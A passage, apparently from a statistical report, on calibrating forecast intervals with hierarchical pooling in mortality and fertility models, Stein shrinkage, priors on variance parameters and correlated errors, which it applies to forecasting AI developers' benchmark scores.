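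The difference in width doesn't always appear, either. *Probabilistic Mortality Forecasting with Varying Age-Specific Survival Improvements* (2013) compared several methods on British and Danish women and found that the original Lee–Carter intervals were about as wide as those of the UN's Bayesian approach. Li and Raftery's comparison used a software package's default settings, so some of the very low coverage may be due to them.

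Using smoking as a predictor made the intervals for men 30 percent narrower than bayesLife's, with the same coverage. Deaths from smoking are unusually predictable because they follow the smoking by decades. The gain was smaller for women, and when the smoking model forecast only 2010–2015, its 80 percent intervals contained 97 percent of outcomes, so they were much too wide.

### Intervals corrected after the test

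The studies discussed so far fitted a model and reported its coverage. *Multi-dimensional Mortality* (Clark, 2026) also measured how far its intervals fell short of their stated coverage, then widened them. Its system, MDMx, forecasts death rates for both sexes and every age in about 50 populations with good records.

MDMx pools by pulling each country's recent trend toward a target that is 80 percent the average trend of all countries and 20 percent the country's own. Clark chose these weights by trying 231 combinations. They are the same for every country, whereas in ordinary partial pooling a country with a long, steady record keeps more of its own trend. The search also included the average trend among countries with similar mortality patterns, but the best weight for it was zero. Russia and the Czech Republic, for example, belong to the same group, but one was stagnating while the other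 improved quickly. Series that are similar at one time do not necessarily change in similar ways afterwards, which is a reason not to group AI developers by their current scores.

Clark forecast up to 15 years ahead from six starting dates, spaced ten years apart from 1960 to 2010, which gave 1,934 test points. The 95 percent intervals contained 86.9 percent of outcomes, and the 80 percent intervals contained 75.7 percent. Widening all the intervals by a factor of 1.57 raised these figures to 93.7 and 87.3 percent.

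The factor came from the same forecast errors that Clark used to measure coverage, so 93.7 percent is not really a held-out result. Almost any set of intervals can reach roughly the right coverage if stretched to fit the misses. The raw 86.9 percent is a better guide to how the system would have done in real use. A stricter procedure would have set the factor using the earlier starting dates and tested it on the later ones.

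The correction also made the 80 percent intervals too wide while leaving the 95 percent intervals slightly too narrow. This suggests that the errors don't follow a bell curve. If they did, with 1.57 times the predicted spread, the raw 80 percent intervals would have contained only 59 percent of outcomes, but they contained 76 percent. Most forecasts were therefore closer than the factor implies, and a few large misses pushed the factor up. No single factor can correct both the 80 and 95 percent intervals when errors follow this pattern. The 2013 model had a milder form of the same problem, with good 80 percent intervals but too many outcomes outside the 95 percent ones.

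The 1,934 forecast errors have a lot in common within each starting date. Forecasts from 1980 missed by 1.94 years on average and were too high by 1.88 years on average, so nearly all the error was in one direction. Forecasts from 2000 were too low by 0.96 years on average. Each starting date adds hundreds of test points but only one example of how the average country departs from its expected path. The effective sample for measuring that departure is therefore closer to six than to 1,934, and it is one for the 2013 test, which has a single starting date.

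Clark also left out years with wars or serious epidemics, so the coverage figures apply only to normal years, much as the 2013 test's figures apply only to countries without HIV epidemics. A user of the forecasts can't know in advance whether a year will be normal.

None of these tests covers horizons longer than 15 years, although the UN forecasts to 2100. Clark (2026), in *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space*, compared four methods, including a rewritten version of bayesLife, at horizons of up to 50 years. The rewritten bayesLife had the smallest errors up to about 12 years ahead. After that its forecasts rose too fast, and over all horizons they were 3.3 years too high on average, while Lee–Carter forecasts were 3.2 years too low. The original software might do somewhat better or worse. Still, the result fits the UN's decision to lower the model's forecasts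 by hand for 56 countries and areas. Intervals can have good coverage over ten years even when the forecasts have a steady bias that only becomes large later.

### Fertility forecasts and the countries that went first

The UN uses a similar hierarchical model, BayesTFR, to forecast the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have if she lived her whole life under one period's birth rates. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (Ciganda, Morini and colleagues, 2026) tested BayesTFR against four alternatives in 144 countries and territories. The researchers made 15-year forecasts from 1995, 2000 and 2006, each time refitting every model using only data up to the starting year.

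One alternative, called drift, extends each country's own recent trend. The other three are a linear regression, a more flexible spline regression that fits connected line segments, and a small neural network called NeuralTFR. Each learns a single rule from all countries together and applies it to a country's current fertility and recent changes. The country's identity is not an input, so all three use complete pooling.

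| Method | Typical error | What it pools |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | 12.6% | Only the errors used to set its intervals |
| Linear regression | 9.7% | Everything |
| BayesTFR | 9.0% | Partial pooling of country parameters |
| NeuralTFR | 8.4% | Everything |
| Spline regression | 8.3% | Everything |

Pooling the trend made a large difference for fertility. Drift already builds its intervals from the errors of all countries, but they scored far worse than those of the other methods because they were in the wrong places. For women's life expectancy, by contrast, a country's own trend was a good enough guide. Fertility falls, levels off and sometimes recovers, so extending the last few years in a straight line often fails, and data from other countries help show where the trend is likely to bend. It is an open question whether AI developers' scores behave more like fertility or life expectancy.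 If they keep rising in nearly straight lines, pooling the errors may be more useful than pooling the trend.

BayesTFR's country-specific parameters gave it no advantage over the simpler pooled rules. The spline regression had slightly smaller errors than BayesTFR and slightly better 80 percent intervals, scored by width plus a penalty for misses. The difference in average error between NeuralTFR and BayesTFR could be due to chance. So a simple shared rule with the right predictors may do as well as a full hierarchical model, at least with this many series.

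Over all 144 populations, BayesTFR's intervals came close to their stated coverage. Ciganda and colleagues also split the results by fertility at the start of the forecast. For populations that started with between 1.5 and 2.1 births per woman, the 80 percent intervals' coverage dropped to about 63 percent in years 11 to 15. Most misses were below the interval. Over all 15 years, 19.6 percent of outcomes in this group fell below it, about twice the expected share.

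The likely cause is the set of countries BayesTFR used to estimate how fertility recovers. The model assumes that once fertility has finished falling, it moves toward a long-term level, and it estimates that level using countries where fertility had already started to rise again. The first version used 21 such countries, 19 of them in Europe. Not all countries that reached low fertility later had the same recovery. On average, fertility fell in countries that started above about 1.5 births per woman, while BayesTFR forecast increases for those starting below 1.66.

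Many of the recoveries were also temporary. By 2006, fertility had fallen below 1.5 in 55 countries and territories. In 40 of them it later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but in 32 of those 40 it has since fallen back below 1.5. A model fitted during these recoveries would have treated them as lasting.

Exchangeability failed here because the countries that went first were not a random sample of those that followed, and there was no way to detect this from the model's own data. A hierarchical model of AI developers would have the same weakness, since all its information about progress at high scores would come from the one or two developers that reached them early.

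NeuralTFR and the spline regression kept their coverage near 80 percent even for populations that started below 1.5. The spline's coverage, however, depended on a setting that controls how smoothly its rule changes from one forecast year to the next. With the chosen value, its 80 percent intervals for these populations contained 79.6 percent of outcomes in years 11 to 15, but with a tenth of that value they contained only 64.7 percent. The two values had almost the same loss (0.1662 and 0.1664) on the validation data that Ciganda and colleagues used to choose between them, so a forecaster could easily have picked the worse one without any warning.

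Coverage also varied a lot between populations. NeuralTFR's 95 percent intervals contained every outcome in 57 percent of populations, but fewer than 80 percent of outcomes in 6 percent of populations. Some of this is luck, since one unexpected turn can put many consecutive years outside the interval. With so few independent outcomes per country, it is hard to tell an unlucky country from one whose intervals are wrong. The 2013 test has only two outcomes per country. Intervals with true coverage of 50 percent would contain both outcomes a quarter of the time, so the test can't establish that the intervals are right for any particular country.

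### Outcomes that are themselves estimates

Many of the "observed" life expectancies in these tests are estimates by the UN, and the model was built to improve the UN's own forecasts. In their 2014 paper on women and men, Raftery and colleagues note that only 56 percent of countries have had reliable or fairly reliable statistics on adult deaths since 1990. In Africa, 91 percent of countries have lacked them. For 49 countries and areas, the UN has only child mortality data to work from.

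This could bias coverage in either direction. If the UN fills a gap by continuing a smooth trend, the "outcome" will probably be close to a forecast that also continues the trend, and the intervals will look better than they are. If a new survey leads the UN to revise a country's level, even a good forecast may miss.

In the most extreme cases, there is no observed outcome to test the forecast against. Godwin and Raftery excluded 12 countries from their test because they had no new data for 2010–2015, and the UN's published estimates for them were its own earlier forecasts. Judging by their counts, 11 of the 12 were HIV countries, so data were missing mostly where forecasting was hardest. Sharrow and colleagues kept all 40 of their HIV countries for the same period, so some of their outcomes were probably old forecasts too, and they acknowledge that part of the UN data is modelled. This doesn't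 seem to have raised the coverage of their intervals, which contained 75 percent of life expectancies, compared with 83 percent in Godwin and Raftery's test on 29 countries.

Another problem is that most of these tests use a recent edition of the UN's estimates for both the fitting years and the outcomes, so the fitting data include corrections that nobody could have known about at the cut-off date. Godwin and Raftery also ran a test closer to real forecasting, in which they fitted the model with HIV to the UN's 2012 edition and compared its forecasts for 2010–2015 with the 2015 edition. The average error was 2.17 years, compared with 1.74 when they used the 2015 edition throughout. The sets of countries may not be identical, but one would expect uncorrected data to increase the error. The UN's own forecasts from 2012, which used a much more complex model of the epidemic, missed by 2.70 years.

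The best evidence that the good coverage is not just a product of the UN's methods comes from Li and Raftery, who included only countries with good cause-of-death records. At five years ahead, bayesLife's 80 percent intervals contained 82 percent of outcomes for men and 87 percent for women. Over 15 years, they contained 74 percent of outcomes for men, so they were somewhat too narrow, but much wider than the intervals from methods that treated each country alone.

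## What statistical theory says about a few short series

The life expectancy model used data from 158 countries, while a hierarchical model of AI developers would have data from about six. Statistical theory can quantify how much is lost by having so few series. It also distinguishes the benefits of pooling that apply to every series from those that hold only for the group as a whole.

### Stein's result and the batting averages

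Someone who measures several quantities, each with some noise, would naturally use each measurement as the estimate of its own quantity. The statistician Charles Stein showed that this is not the best choice when there are three or more quantities and the aim is a small total squared error. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, review a simple estimator that does better, which James and Stein published in 1961. Suppose the $k$ measurements $y_i$ have independent bell-curve errors with a variance of 1, and $\mu_i$ is any guess at quantity $i$. The estimator is

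$$\hat\theta_i=\mu_i+\left(1-\frac{k-2}{S}\right)(y_i-\mu_i),\qquad S=\sum_i (y_i-\mu_i)^2$$

$S$ measures how far the measurements lie from the guesses. Noise alone adds $k$ to it on average, so if $S$ is close to $k$, the guesses are probably good, and the estimator moves most of the way toward them. If $S$ is much larger, the estimator stays near the measurements. The raw measurements have an expected total squared error of $k$. The James–Stein estimator's expected total is lower whatever the true values are, and is only 2 if the guesses are exactly right. Shrinking toward the group's own average instead of a prior guess requires estimating that average from the data, so it takes at least four series.

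Efron and Morris tried this on 18 baseball players. They used each player's batting average (the share of at bats that end in a hit) after his first 45 at bats of the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of it. The estimator moved each player's average 79 percent of the way toward the group average. On a scale where each player's luck has a variance of about 1, the total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01.

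Pooling improved the estimates for 15 players and worsened them for three, including Roberto Clemente, who went on to have the best average of the group. He started at .400 and hit .346 for the rest of the season, but his pooled estimate was .290, so pooling slightly increased his error, from 54 thousandths to 56. Efron and Morris had deliberately included him because they knew from earlier seasons that he was an unusually good hitter.

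They also tested a compromise that limits how far any estimate can move from the player's own average. One version gave Clemente .351, which was almost exactly right. But it made the estimate worse for Thurman Munson, who started at .178 and then hit .316. Full shrinkage had raised his estimate to .244, while the compromise raised it only to .218. Forty-five at bats were too few to show that Clemente's high start was mostly skill and Munson's low start was mostly bad luck.

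The guarantee also depends on giving errors in every series equal weight. Morris (1983), in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*, points out that it no longer holds if errors in one series matter even twice as much as the average error in the others. It therefore doesn't apply for anyone who mainly wants to know about the leading AI developer.

When some series are noisier than others, shrinkage changes their ranking too. Efron and Morris also estimated rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest measured rate had a very large standard error and dropped to twelfth after shrinkage. A ranking of developers by fitted rate of progress could change just as much if the top-ranked developer had only a few releases.

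### How much six series can save

Morris gives a formula for how much pooling helps when all series are equally noisy. If the group mean and the between-series spread τ were known, pooling would reduce the variance of the error by a fraction $1-B$, where $B$ is the weight on a series' own data. When both are estimated from $k$ series, the basic version of the estimator achieves a fraction $(k-3)/k$ of that reduction. This is 98 percent for 158 series, 83 percent for the 18 baseball players, 50 percent for six series and zero for three.

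In the earlier example, a developer with three releases had a standard error of 4.2 points a year before pooling and 2.4 after it, with the mean and τ known. If there were six such developers and nothing else to learn from, the standard error after pooling would be about 3.5. (Morris recommends a refinement that does slightly better.)

Each predictor also reduces the saving. Adding computing power as a predictor would reduce it from a half to a third for six developers. Computing power could still be worth including if it explained a lot of the differences between developers, because the remaining spread would be smaller and pooling more useful.

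### Estimating the between-series spread

The main difficulty with a few series is estimating τ. Even if every developer's true rate of progress were known exactly, six rates would be a small sample from the bell curve they came from. The sum of their squared distances from their mean, divided by τ², follows a chi-square distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, which gives a 95 percent range for τ.

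The last column of the table applies each range to the earlier example of a developer with three releases, where the fitted rate is 16, the group mean is 10 and the estimated τ is 3.

| Number of series | 95% range for τ, as a multiple of its estimate | Pooled estimate of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 10.7 to 15.7 |
| 6 | 0.62 to 2.45 | 11.0 to 14.5 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.34 | 11.4 to 12.8 |
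| 158 | 0.90 to 1.12 | 11.7 to 12.3 |

With 158 series, uncertainty about τ hardly matters. With six, the data allow anything from very strong pooling to fairly weak pooling.

In practice, the rates are estimated with noise, which makes this considerably worse. Suppose six developers have three releases each, so that every fitted rate has a sampling variance of 18, and the true τ is 3. The fitted rates should then have a variance of 18 + 9 = 27. The obvious way to estimate τ² is to subtract 18 from the observed variance of the six fitted rates. But about 35 percent of the time, that variance will be below 18 by chance. The estimate of τ is then zero, and the analyst pools completely even though the developers differ. With 158 series, this would happen less than once in a thousand times.

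Even if the six fitted rates had a variance of exactly 27, the 95 percent range for τ would run from 0 to 12. At the top of that range, each developer's own data would get a weight of 89 percent.

Longer records would reduce the noise, but only more series could bring the range below the one in the table, which already assumes no noise. In *Bayesian hierarchical model predicts biopharmaceutical stability indicators and shelf life*, Ferrari, Berger and colleagues (2025) forecast how quickly new batches of a vaccine lose potency, using early measurements of each new batch and 24 to 42 months of records from each of 30 older batches. Fitting each batch separately had given inaccurate forecasts and wide intervals. Their problem was much easier because they could use many long series to inform the short ones, whereas nearly every AI developer's series is short. They also validated the forecasts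 on batches whose early measurements matched those of the older batches, which made success more likely.

### The prior on τ

A Bayesian analysis averages over all plausible values of τ rather than choosing one, weighting each by how well it fits the data and by a prior distribution. With many series, the data largely determine the result, but with six the prior matters a lot because the data barely distinguish between values of τ. In the example with a variance of 27, the best-fitting τ is 3, but the data are still 79 percent as likely if τ is zero.

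The next table shows the results for the developer with a fitted rate of 16. The data are the same in every row.

| Treatment of τ | Estimated rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 16.0 | 4.2 |
| τ fixed at 3, group mean fixed at 10 | 12.0 | 2.4 |
| Uniform prior: every τ equally likely | 12.7 | 3.6 |
| Half-normal prior with a scale of 2 | 10.9 | 2.5 |
| Inverse-gamma (0.001, 0.001) prior on τ² | 10.9 | 2.7 |

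A half-normal distribution is the right half of a bell curve centred on zero, so the half-normal prior in the table gives more weight to small differences between developers than to large ones. Using it instead of the uniform prior makes the interval about 30 percent narrower and lowers its centre by almost two points.

*Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) shows that the inverse-gamma prior in the last row can add substantial information when τ may be small. Analysts long used this prior because they thought it added almost none. In the table's example, it puts nearly 60 percent of the probability on a τ below 1, compared with 11 percent for the uniform prior. Gelman's own example is test coaching programmes in eight schools, where the data supported values of τ up to about 20 points. With an inverse-gamma (1, 1) prior, the estimated distribution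 of τ almost matched the prior, which was concentrated between 0.5 and 5.

Gelman recommended the uniform prior unless there are fewer than about five groups, and six developers are barely above that threshold. When he kept only three of the eight schools, the uniform prior gave substantial probability to unrealistically high values of τ, so the estimates shrank too little. He fixed this with a half-Cauchy prior, which is roughly flat over plausible values and then gradually declines. His blog post *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018) says that he and his colleagues had moved away from uniform priors and now favoured a half-normal with a scale of 1. That choice makes sense only if the analyst has first scaled the data so that a spread of about 1 is plausible.

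Raftery and colleagues set the scale of their inverse-gamma priors from the data, so Gelman's criticism of the supposedly uninformative version doesn't apply directly to the life expectancy model. But any inverse-gamma prior gives almost no probability to a τ very close to zero. With only six developers, the conclusion that they differ would largely come from the prior. Anyone adapting the demographic software to AI developers should therefore change the prior.

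The simulation evidence for half-*t* priors, a family that includes the half-Cauchy, is more mixed than Gelman's examples. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) found that half-*t* priors gave less biased estimates of τ than inverse-gamma priors in most settings. But coverage was generally similar, and the inverse-gamma intervals were shorter.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they combine a handful of clinical trials. Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, look at examples with two to five studies and warn that the exact form of the prior can become crucial. They also explain that Bayesian intervals are calibrated on average, meaning that 80 percent intervals have 80 percent coverage over many problems in which τ is drawn from the prior. Coverage tends to be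 too high when the true τ is near the low end of the prior and too low when it is near the high end. Röver and colleagues consider overestimating τ the less harmful mistake, because it moves the analysis toward treating each study separately. For AI developers, this favours a fairly wide prior, with results for a narrower one shown alongside.

### Why plug-in intervals are too narrow

Empirical Bayes methods estimate τ and the group mean from the data, without needing a prior on τ, and insert the estimates into the pooling formula. The simplest intervals treat these estimates as the true values, as in the second row of the table above. This makes little difference with hundreds of series, but it makes the intervals too narrow with a few.

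Morris worked out a correction. For $k$ equally noisy series with sampling variance $v$, he estimates the shrinkage toward the group mean $\bar y$ as

$$\hat C=\frac{k-3}{k-1}\cdot\frac{v}{v+\hat\tau^2}$$

and gives series $i$ an error variance of

$$s_i^2 = v\left(1-\frac{k-1}{k}\hat C\right)+\frac{2}{k-3}\,\hat C^2\,(y_i-\bar y)^2$$

The first term accounts for uncertainty about the group mean. The second accounts for uncertainty about τ, and it grows with a series' distance from the mean. A developer near the mean gets almost the same estimate whatever τ is, but the estimate for one far from the mean depends heavily on τ.

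For the developer with a fitted rate of 16, the correction gives an estimate of 13.6 and a standard error of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the plug-in method. The corrected 80 percent interval extends 5.1 points either side of the estimate, compared with 5.4 without pooling. So with only six short series, pooling hardly narrows the fastest developer's interval once the correction is applied. With 158 series, the corrected standard error would be 2.5.

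Morris had no formal proof that the corrected intervals reach their stated coverage, but calculations and simulations suggested that they do, and that they are too wide when τ is small. On the baseball data, the corrected 95 percent intervals contained the final averages of all 18 players and were 37 percent shorter than the ordinary intervals, which missed one player, Munson.

That success depended on the players being similar. Morris warns that adding a pitcher's batting average, or the success rate of a new product, would probably make the estimates worse for everyone. Deciding which companies count as AI developers is therefore part of the statistical model, and with six series, one badly chosen member has a large effect.

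### Coverage on average and coverage for one developer

Even when the group mean and τ are known exactly, a pooled interval's coverage depends on the developer's true rate. The table below uses the three-release developer again, with a group mean of 10 and a τ of 3. It shows how often nominal 80 percent intervals would contain the true rate and how often they would contain the score one year after the latest release.

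| True rate | Coverage for the rate | Coverage for the score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (average) | 97% | 89% |
| 13 (one τ above average) | 79% | 79% |
| 16 (two τ above average) | 27% | 55% |

Over all developers drawn from the bell curve, both columns average exactly 80 percent. But the intervals for the fastest developers contain the outcome much less often, and nearly all the misses are outcomes above the interval. The score column is less extreme because the scatter of the new score widens the interval.

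This calculation assumes that the true rates follow a bell curve. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) shows that if they don't, even average coverage can fall below the nominal level. Nominal 95 percent intervals can have coverage as low as 74 percent, and the same formula gives a minimum of 39 percent for nominal 80 percent intervals. These worst cases require very strong shrinkage. For 90 and 95 percent intervals, the loss of coverage stays under 5 points if each series' own data get a weight of at least 0.3. The three-release developer's weight is 0.33, just above that threshold.

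Armstrong and colleagues therefore built wider intervals that have at least the stated coverage on average across the series, whatever the shape of the distribution. When the true distribution is a bell curve and the weight on a series' own data is at least 0.1, the 95 percent intervals are at most about 11 percent longer than the standard ones. In an application to the effects of growing up in different parts of the United States, the wider intervals were only 12 to 25 percent as long as intervals without pooling.

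The guarantee has two limits that matter for AI developers. It holds only as the number of series becomes large, and the simulations that support it used at least 100. It also applies to average coverage across the series, not to each one separately. The intervals have too little coverage for series far from the value they shrink toward, and the data can't show which series those are. Armstrong and colleagues defend this by arguing that anyone who uses shrinkage has already chosen to favour the group's overall performance over protection for each member. This is reasonable for someone assessing hundreds of neighbourhoods, but someone who wants to know how capable the leading developer will be next year hasn't made that choice.

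The intervals in *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage* (Yu and Hoff, 2016) have the right coverage for every series but still borrow some information from the others, so they are narrower on average than intervals based on each series alone. According to Armstrong and colleagues, however, when the sampling variances are known, a 95 percent interval with guaranteed coverage for each series can be at most 15 percent shorter than the ordinary one. Most of the narrowing from pooling comes from giving up the guarantee for individual series.

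### One forecasting rule for all series

Other theory gives more support for pooling series that differ. *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (Montero-Manso and Hyndman, 2020) compares local methods, which fit a separate rule to each series, with global methods, which fit one rule to all of them. A global rule is a form of complete pooling, but it takes a series' own past values as input, as the spline regression for fertility does, so series with different histories can get different forecasts.

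Montero-Manso and Hyndman prove that a global rule can reproduce any set of forecasts that local rules can make if it uses enough past values, so the series don't have to be alike for a global rule to work. They also derive a limit on how much worse a method can do on new data than on the data used to fit it. The limit loosens as the set of candidate rules grows. Adding series tightens it for a global method, which fits one rule to all the series, but not for a local method, which fits a separate rule to each. If both methods use the same set of candidate rules, the main term in the limit is about 2.4 times smaller for the global method with six series, and 12.6 times smaller with 158.

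Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. On 617 monthly series from an old forecasting competition, one linear rule with 25 parameters was more accurate than standard methods that fitted each series separately and used about 1,600 parameters in all. But on a mixed set of 100,000 series, measured at intervals from hourly to yearly, simple global rules were less accurate than the local methods until the researchers grouped the series by frequency.

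The smallest collection tested had 56 series, so the results are weak evidence about a collection of six. The theory also assumes that the series are independent and that the forecaster cares about the average error. For a single series, the local method has the better worst-case limit when both methods choose from the same set of rules. A rule that uses values from 25 steps back also cannot be applied to a developer with only four releases.

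### How many forecasts a calibration check needs

Theory can't guarantee good intervals for six developers, so the case for any method has to rest on held-out tests, which also need many forecasts. Calibrated 80 percent intervals would contain all six outcomes 26 percent of the time, so six hits out of six would not show that the intervals are too wide. With calibrated intervals, the chance of getting only hits doesn't fall below the usual 5 percent threshold until there are 14 forecasts.

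Detecting intervals that are too narrow is also hard. With six outcomes, a test at the 5 percent level rejects calibration only if two or fewer fall inside their intervals. If the true coverage were 50 percent, the test would detect the problem only 34 percent of the time.

The next table shows roughly how many independent forecasts a test needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting intervals that are too narrow, if it wrongly rejects calibrated intervals 5 percent of the time.

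| True coverage of nominal 80% intervals | Independent forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 530 |
| 70% | 140 |
| 60% | 36 |
| 50% | 16 |

The main test of the life expectancy model used 316 forecasts. If they are treated as independent, that was enough to detect a true coverage of 70 percent, but the test might have missed a true coverage of 75 percent. With one forecast every six months for each of six AI developers, collecting 140 forecasts would take more than eleven years. Matching the information in 140 independent forecasts would take even longer if the forecast errors tend to go in the same direction.

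## Shared shocks and forecasts of the leading series

Partial pooling leaves two problems unsolved. Forecast errors in different series can be correlated, in which case the forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. The forecast for the leading series, usually the one people most want, can't draw on data from a series further ahead.

### Correlated errors and effective sample size

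Suppose that *n* forecasts have errors with the same variance σ², and that every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

With independent errors it would be σ²/*n*. The *n* correlated forecasts therefore measure the average error only as precisely as a smaller number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

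For 158 countries and a correlation of 0.05, this effective sample size is about 18. Nobody could detect such a weak correlation in a single pair of countries with about ten observations each, but there are 12,403 pairs. As *n* grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.05, any number of countries provides no more information than 20 independent ones.

The loss is much smaller for coverage. A symmetric interval misses when the error is large, whatever its sign, and two weakly correlated errors often have the same sign but are only slightly more likely than independent errors to be large at the same time. If the intervals are calibrated and the errors are normally distributed, a small correlation of ρ between errors produces a correlation of only about 0.63ρ² between hits on 80 percent intervals. The table shows the effective sample size for both purposes.

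| Error correlation | 158 countries: average error | 158 countries: coverage | Six developers: average error | Six developers: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18 | 127 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| 0.11 | 9 | 72 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 16 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 6 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

Weak correlation would therefore only slightly weaken the evidence from the good coverage in the 2013 test of the life expectancy model, but it would greatly weaken the evidence on whether the forecasts were too high or too low on average. Strong correlation would leave almost no evidence of either kind, however many countries there are.

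### Correlation between neighbouring countries

The life expectancy model treats the random errors of different countries as independent. Raftery and colleagues checked this assumption in the eight countries of South Asia by correlating each pair of countries' departures from the model's expected gains. The 28 correlations range from −0.28 to 0.34, and most are close to zero. The life expectancies themselves have correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but nearly any two series that rise steadily are highly correlated, and the model already accounts for the rise.

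Raftery and colleagues conclude that the model accounts for all or most of the correlation in the region. That is fair for any single pair, but the 28 correlations average 0.04, and their scatter gives this average a standard error of roughly 0.03. The data therefore can't distinguish independence from an average correlation of 0.09, which would reduce 158 countries to an effective sample of about ten for the average error. (Countries on different continents probably have weaker correlations than neighbours do.)

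The check also had little effect on the regional forecast that prompted it. India has 75 percent of the region's population, so the regional average mostly follows India. A correlation of 0.04 between all pairs would raise the variance of that average by only about 3 percent.

Correlation matters more for fertility. Fosdick and Raftery (2014) report in *Regional probabilistic fertility forecasting by modeling between-country correlations* that the UN's fertility model had roughly the right coverage for individual countries. But when they combined its forecasts into averages for 22 world regions, the 80 percent intervals contained only 68 percent of outcomes. Independent errors partly cancel in an average. If forecasts for neighbouring countries miss in the same direction, their errors cancel less, and an interval that assumes independence is too narrow.

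They estimated the correlation for each pair from whether the two countries shared a border, had the same colonial ruler after 1945, and belonged to the same UN region. Even the best-documented pairs had only 11 five-year periods in common, too few to measure each pair's correlation directly. When both countries have fewer than five births per woman, the estimated correlation is 0.11 for unrelated countries and 0.46 for neighbours in the same region. When at least one has higher fertility, the estimates fall to 0.05 and 0.13.

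Adding these correlations widens the regional intervals but leaves each country's own interval unchanged. Coverage rose from 68 to 75 percent for the 80 percent regional intervals, and from 89 to 94 percent for the 95 percent intervals. The test was not entirely held-out, because the forecasts started in 1990 but Fosdick and Raftery estimated the correlations from data up to 2010. In the long run, once every country has low fertility, correlation adds only 10 percent to the variance of the forecast for Northern America, where 90 percent of the women live in one country. It triples the variance for Eastern Africa, which has 18 countries of more even size.

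The frontier of AI capability also combines several series, although as a maximum and not an average, so correlated errors matter there too.

### COVID-19

The data behind the life expectancy model contain many national disasters but no global one. *The 2019–21 decline in global life expectancy*, an article in the online population research magazine N-IUSSP, notes that mass killings in Cambodia and Rwanda barely affected the world trend. HIV lowered life expectancy in Eswatini by as much as 17 years, but the global average kept rising. After more than 70 years of uninterrupted gains, the global average fell by an estimated 0.92 years in 2020 and another 0.72 in 2021.

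A statistical model fitted to the years before 2020 could hardly have estimated the risk of such an event. Fourteen five-year periods without a global fall are compatible, at the 95 percent level, with a chance of up to 19 percent per period. Data from more countries would not lower that upper limit, because they would cover the same fourteen periods.

Islam, Jdanov and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of covid-19 pandemic on life expectancy and premature mortality in 2020*, compared life expectancy in 37 countries with forecasts from the Lee-Carter method. They made the forecasts after the event but fitted them only to data from 2005–2019, so the comparison works like a held-out test. Life expectancy was below the 95 percent interval in about 31 countries and above it in New Zealand and Taiwan, leaving about four of the 37 outcomes, or 11 percent, inside. The largest shortfalls were 2.3 years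 in Russia and 2.0 in the United States.

This failure was due to narrow intervals as well as the pandemic. The 95 percent interval for the United States extended only about 0.17 years either side of the forecast, and Lee–Carter intervals had already proved much too narrow in ordinary years. Islam and colleagues also used the method to forecast 2015, when there was a bad flu season, and life expectancy in most countries fell short of the forecast then too, which suggests that small shared shocks are common.

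The hierarchical model's wider intervals would have done better. In the 2013 test, its 80 percent intervals for the first five-year period had an average half-width of 1.3 years. *Life expectancy changes since COVID-19* (Schöley, Aburto and colleagues, 2022) estimated how far life expectancy in 29 countries, most of them in Europe, was below its pre-pandemic trend in 2021. All 29 were below trend, 18 of them by less than 1.3 years, so intervals with that half-width around the trend would have covered 62 percent of outcomes. Intervals with the narrowest half-width in the 2013 test, 0.7 years, would have covered only 8 of the 29. These comparisons are rough because the model's intervals were for men and for five-year averages, which dilute a two-year shock.

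The shortfalls ranged from 2.4 months in Norway to 46.2 in Bulgaria. They averaged 17 months, with a standard deviation of 12 across countries, so the shared part accounts for about two thirds of the mean squared error. *Widening East-West inequality in life expectancy in Europe during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Shkolnikov, Timonin and colleagues, 2026) found that losses in Eastern and Western Europe overlapped in 2020. In 2021, men's life expectancy was 2.9 years below the forecast in the East but 1.0 below it in the West.

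Factors outside the mortality series best explained these differences. In the first wave, countries with more incoming flights had more excess deaths, with a rank correlation of 0.78. In 2021, differences in vaccination and trust in government accounted for about half of the gap between East and West. A statistical model that adds the same shock to every series would therefore also have been wrong, because each country needed its own sensitivity to the shock. Similarly, a shared shock such as the arrival of reasoning models may help some AI developers earlier and more than others.

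Some mortality models include a shared error. Robben, Antonio and Devriendt (2021), in *Assessing the impact of the COVID-19 shock*, use Li and Lee's model, which splits each country's death rates into a common European trend and a national deviation. The common trend is a random walk, so one bad year moves all countries' forecasts together. The national deviations tend to settle around a stable level.

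Forecasters then had to decide how much weight to give the 2020 observation. Robben and colleagues let users choose the weight, and the forecasts change more as it increases. The British actuaries' standard model gave the observation a weight of zero. Leaving out 2020 is sensible if the pandemic was a temporary interruption, but it also removes the only direct evidence on how large a global shock can be. *The long shadow of pandemic* (2026) keeps the pandemic years in a model of American mortality and adds a separate term for sudden jumps. Without that term, the pandemic's effects appear in the fit as a lasting change in the pattern of improvement across ages, which biases the long-term forecasts.

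The choice would be harder for AI, because mortality eventually moved back toward its old trend, whereas a new training technique usually stays in use. A forecaster who gives zero weight to a sudden jump in scores might miss the start of a new trend.

### Shrinking shock terms toward zero

Susmann and Alkema (2024), in *Flexibly Modeling Shocks to Demographic and Health Indicators with Bayesian Shrinkage Priors*, give shocks a separate place in the life expectancy model. Their version replaces the double-logistic curve with a more flexible one and subtracts a shock δ that cannot be negative:

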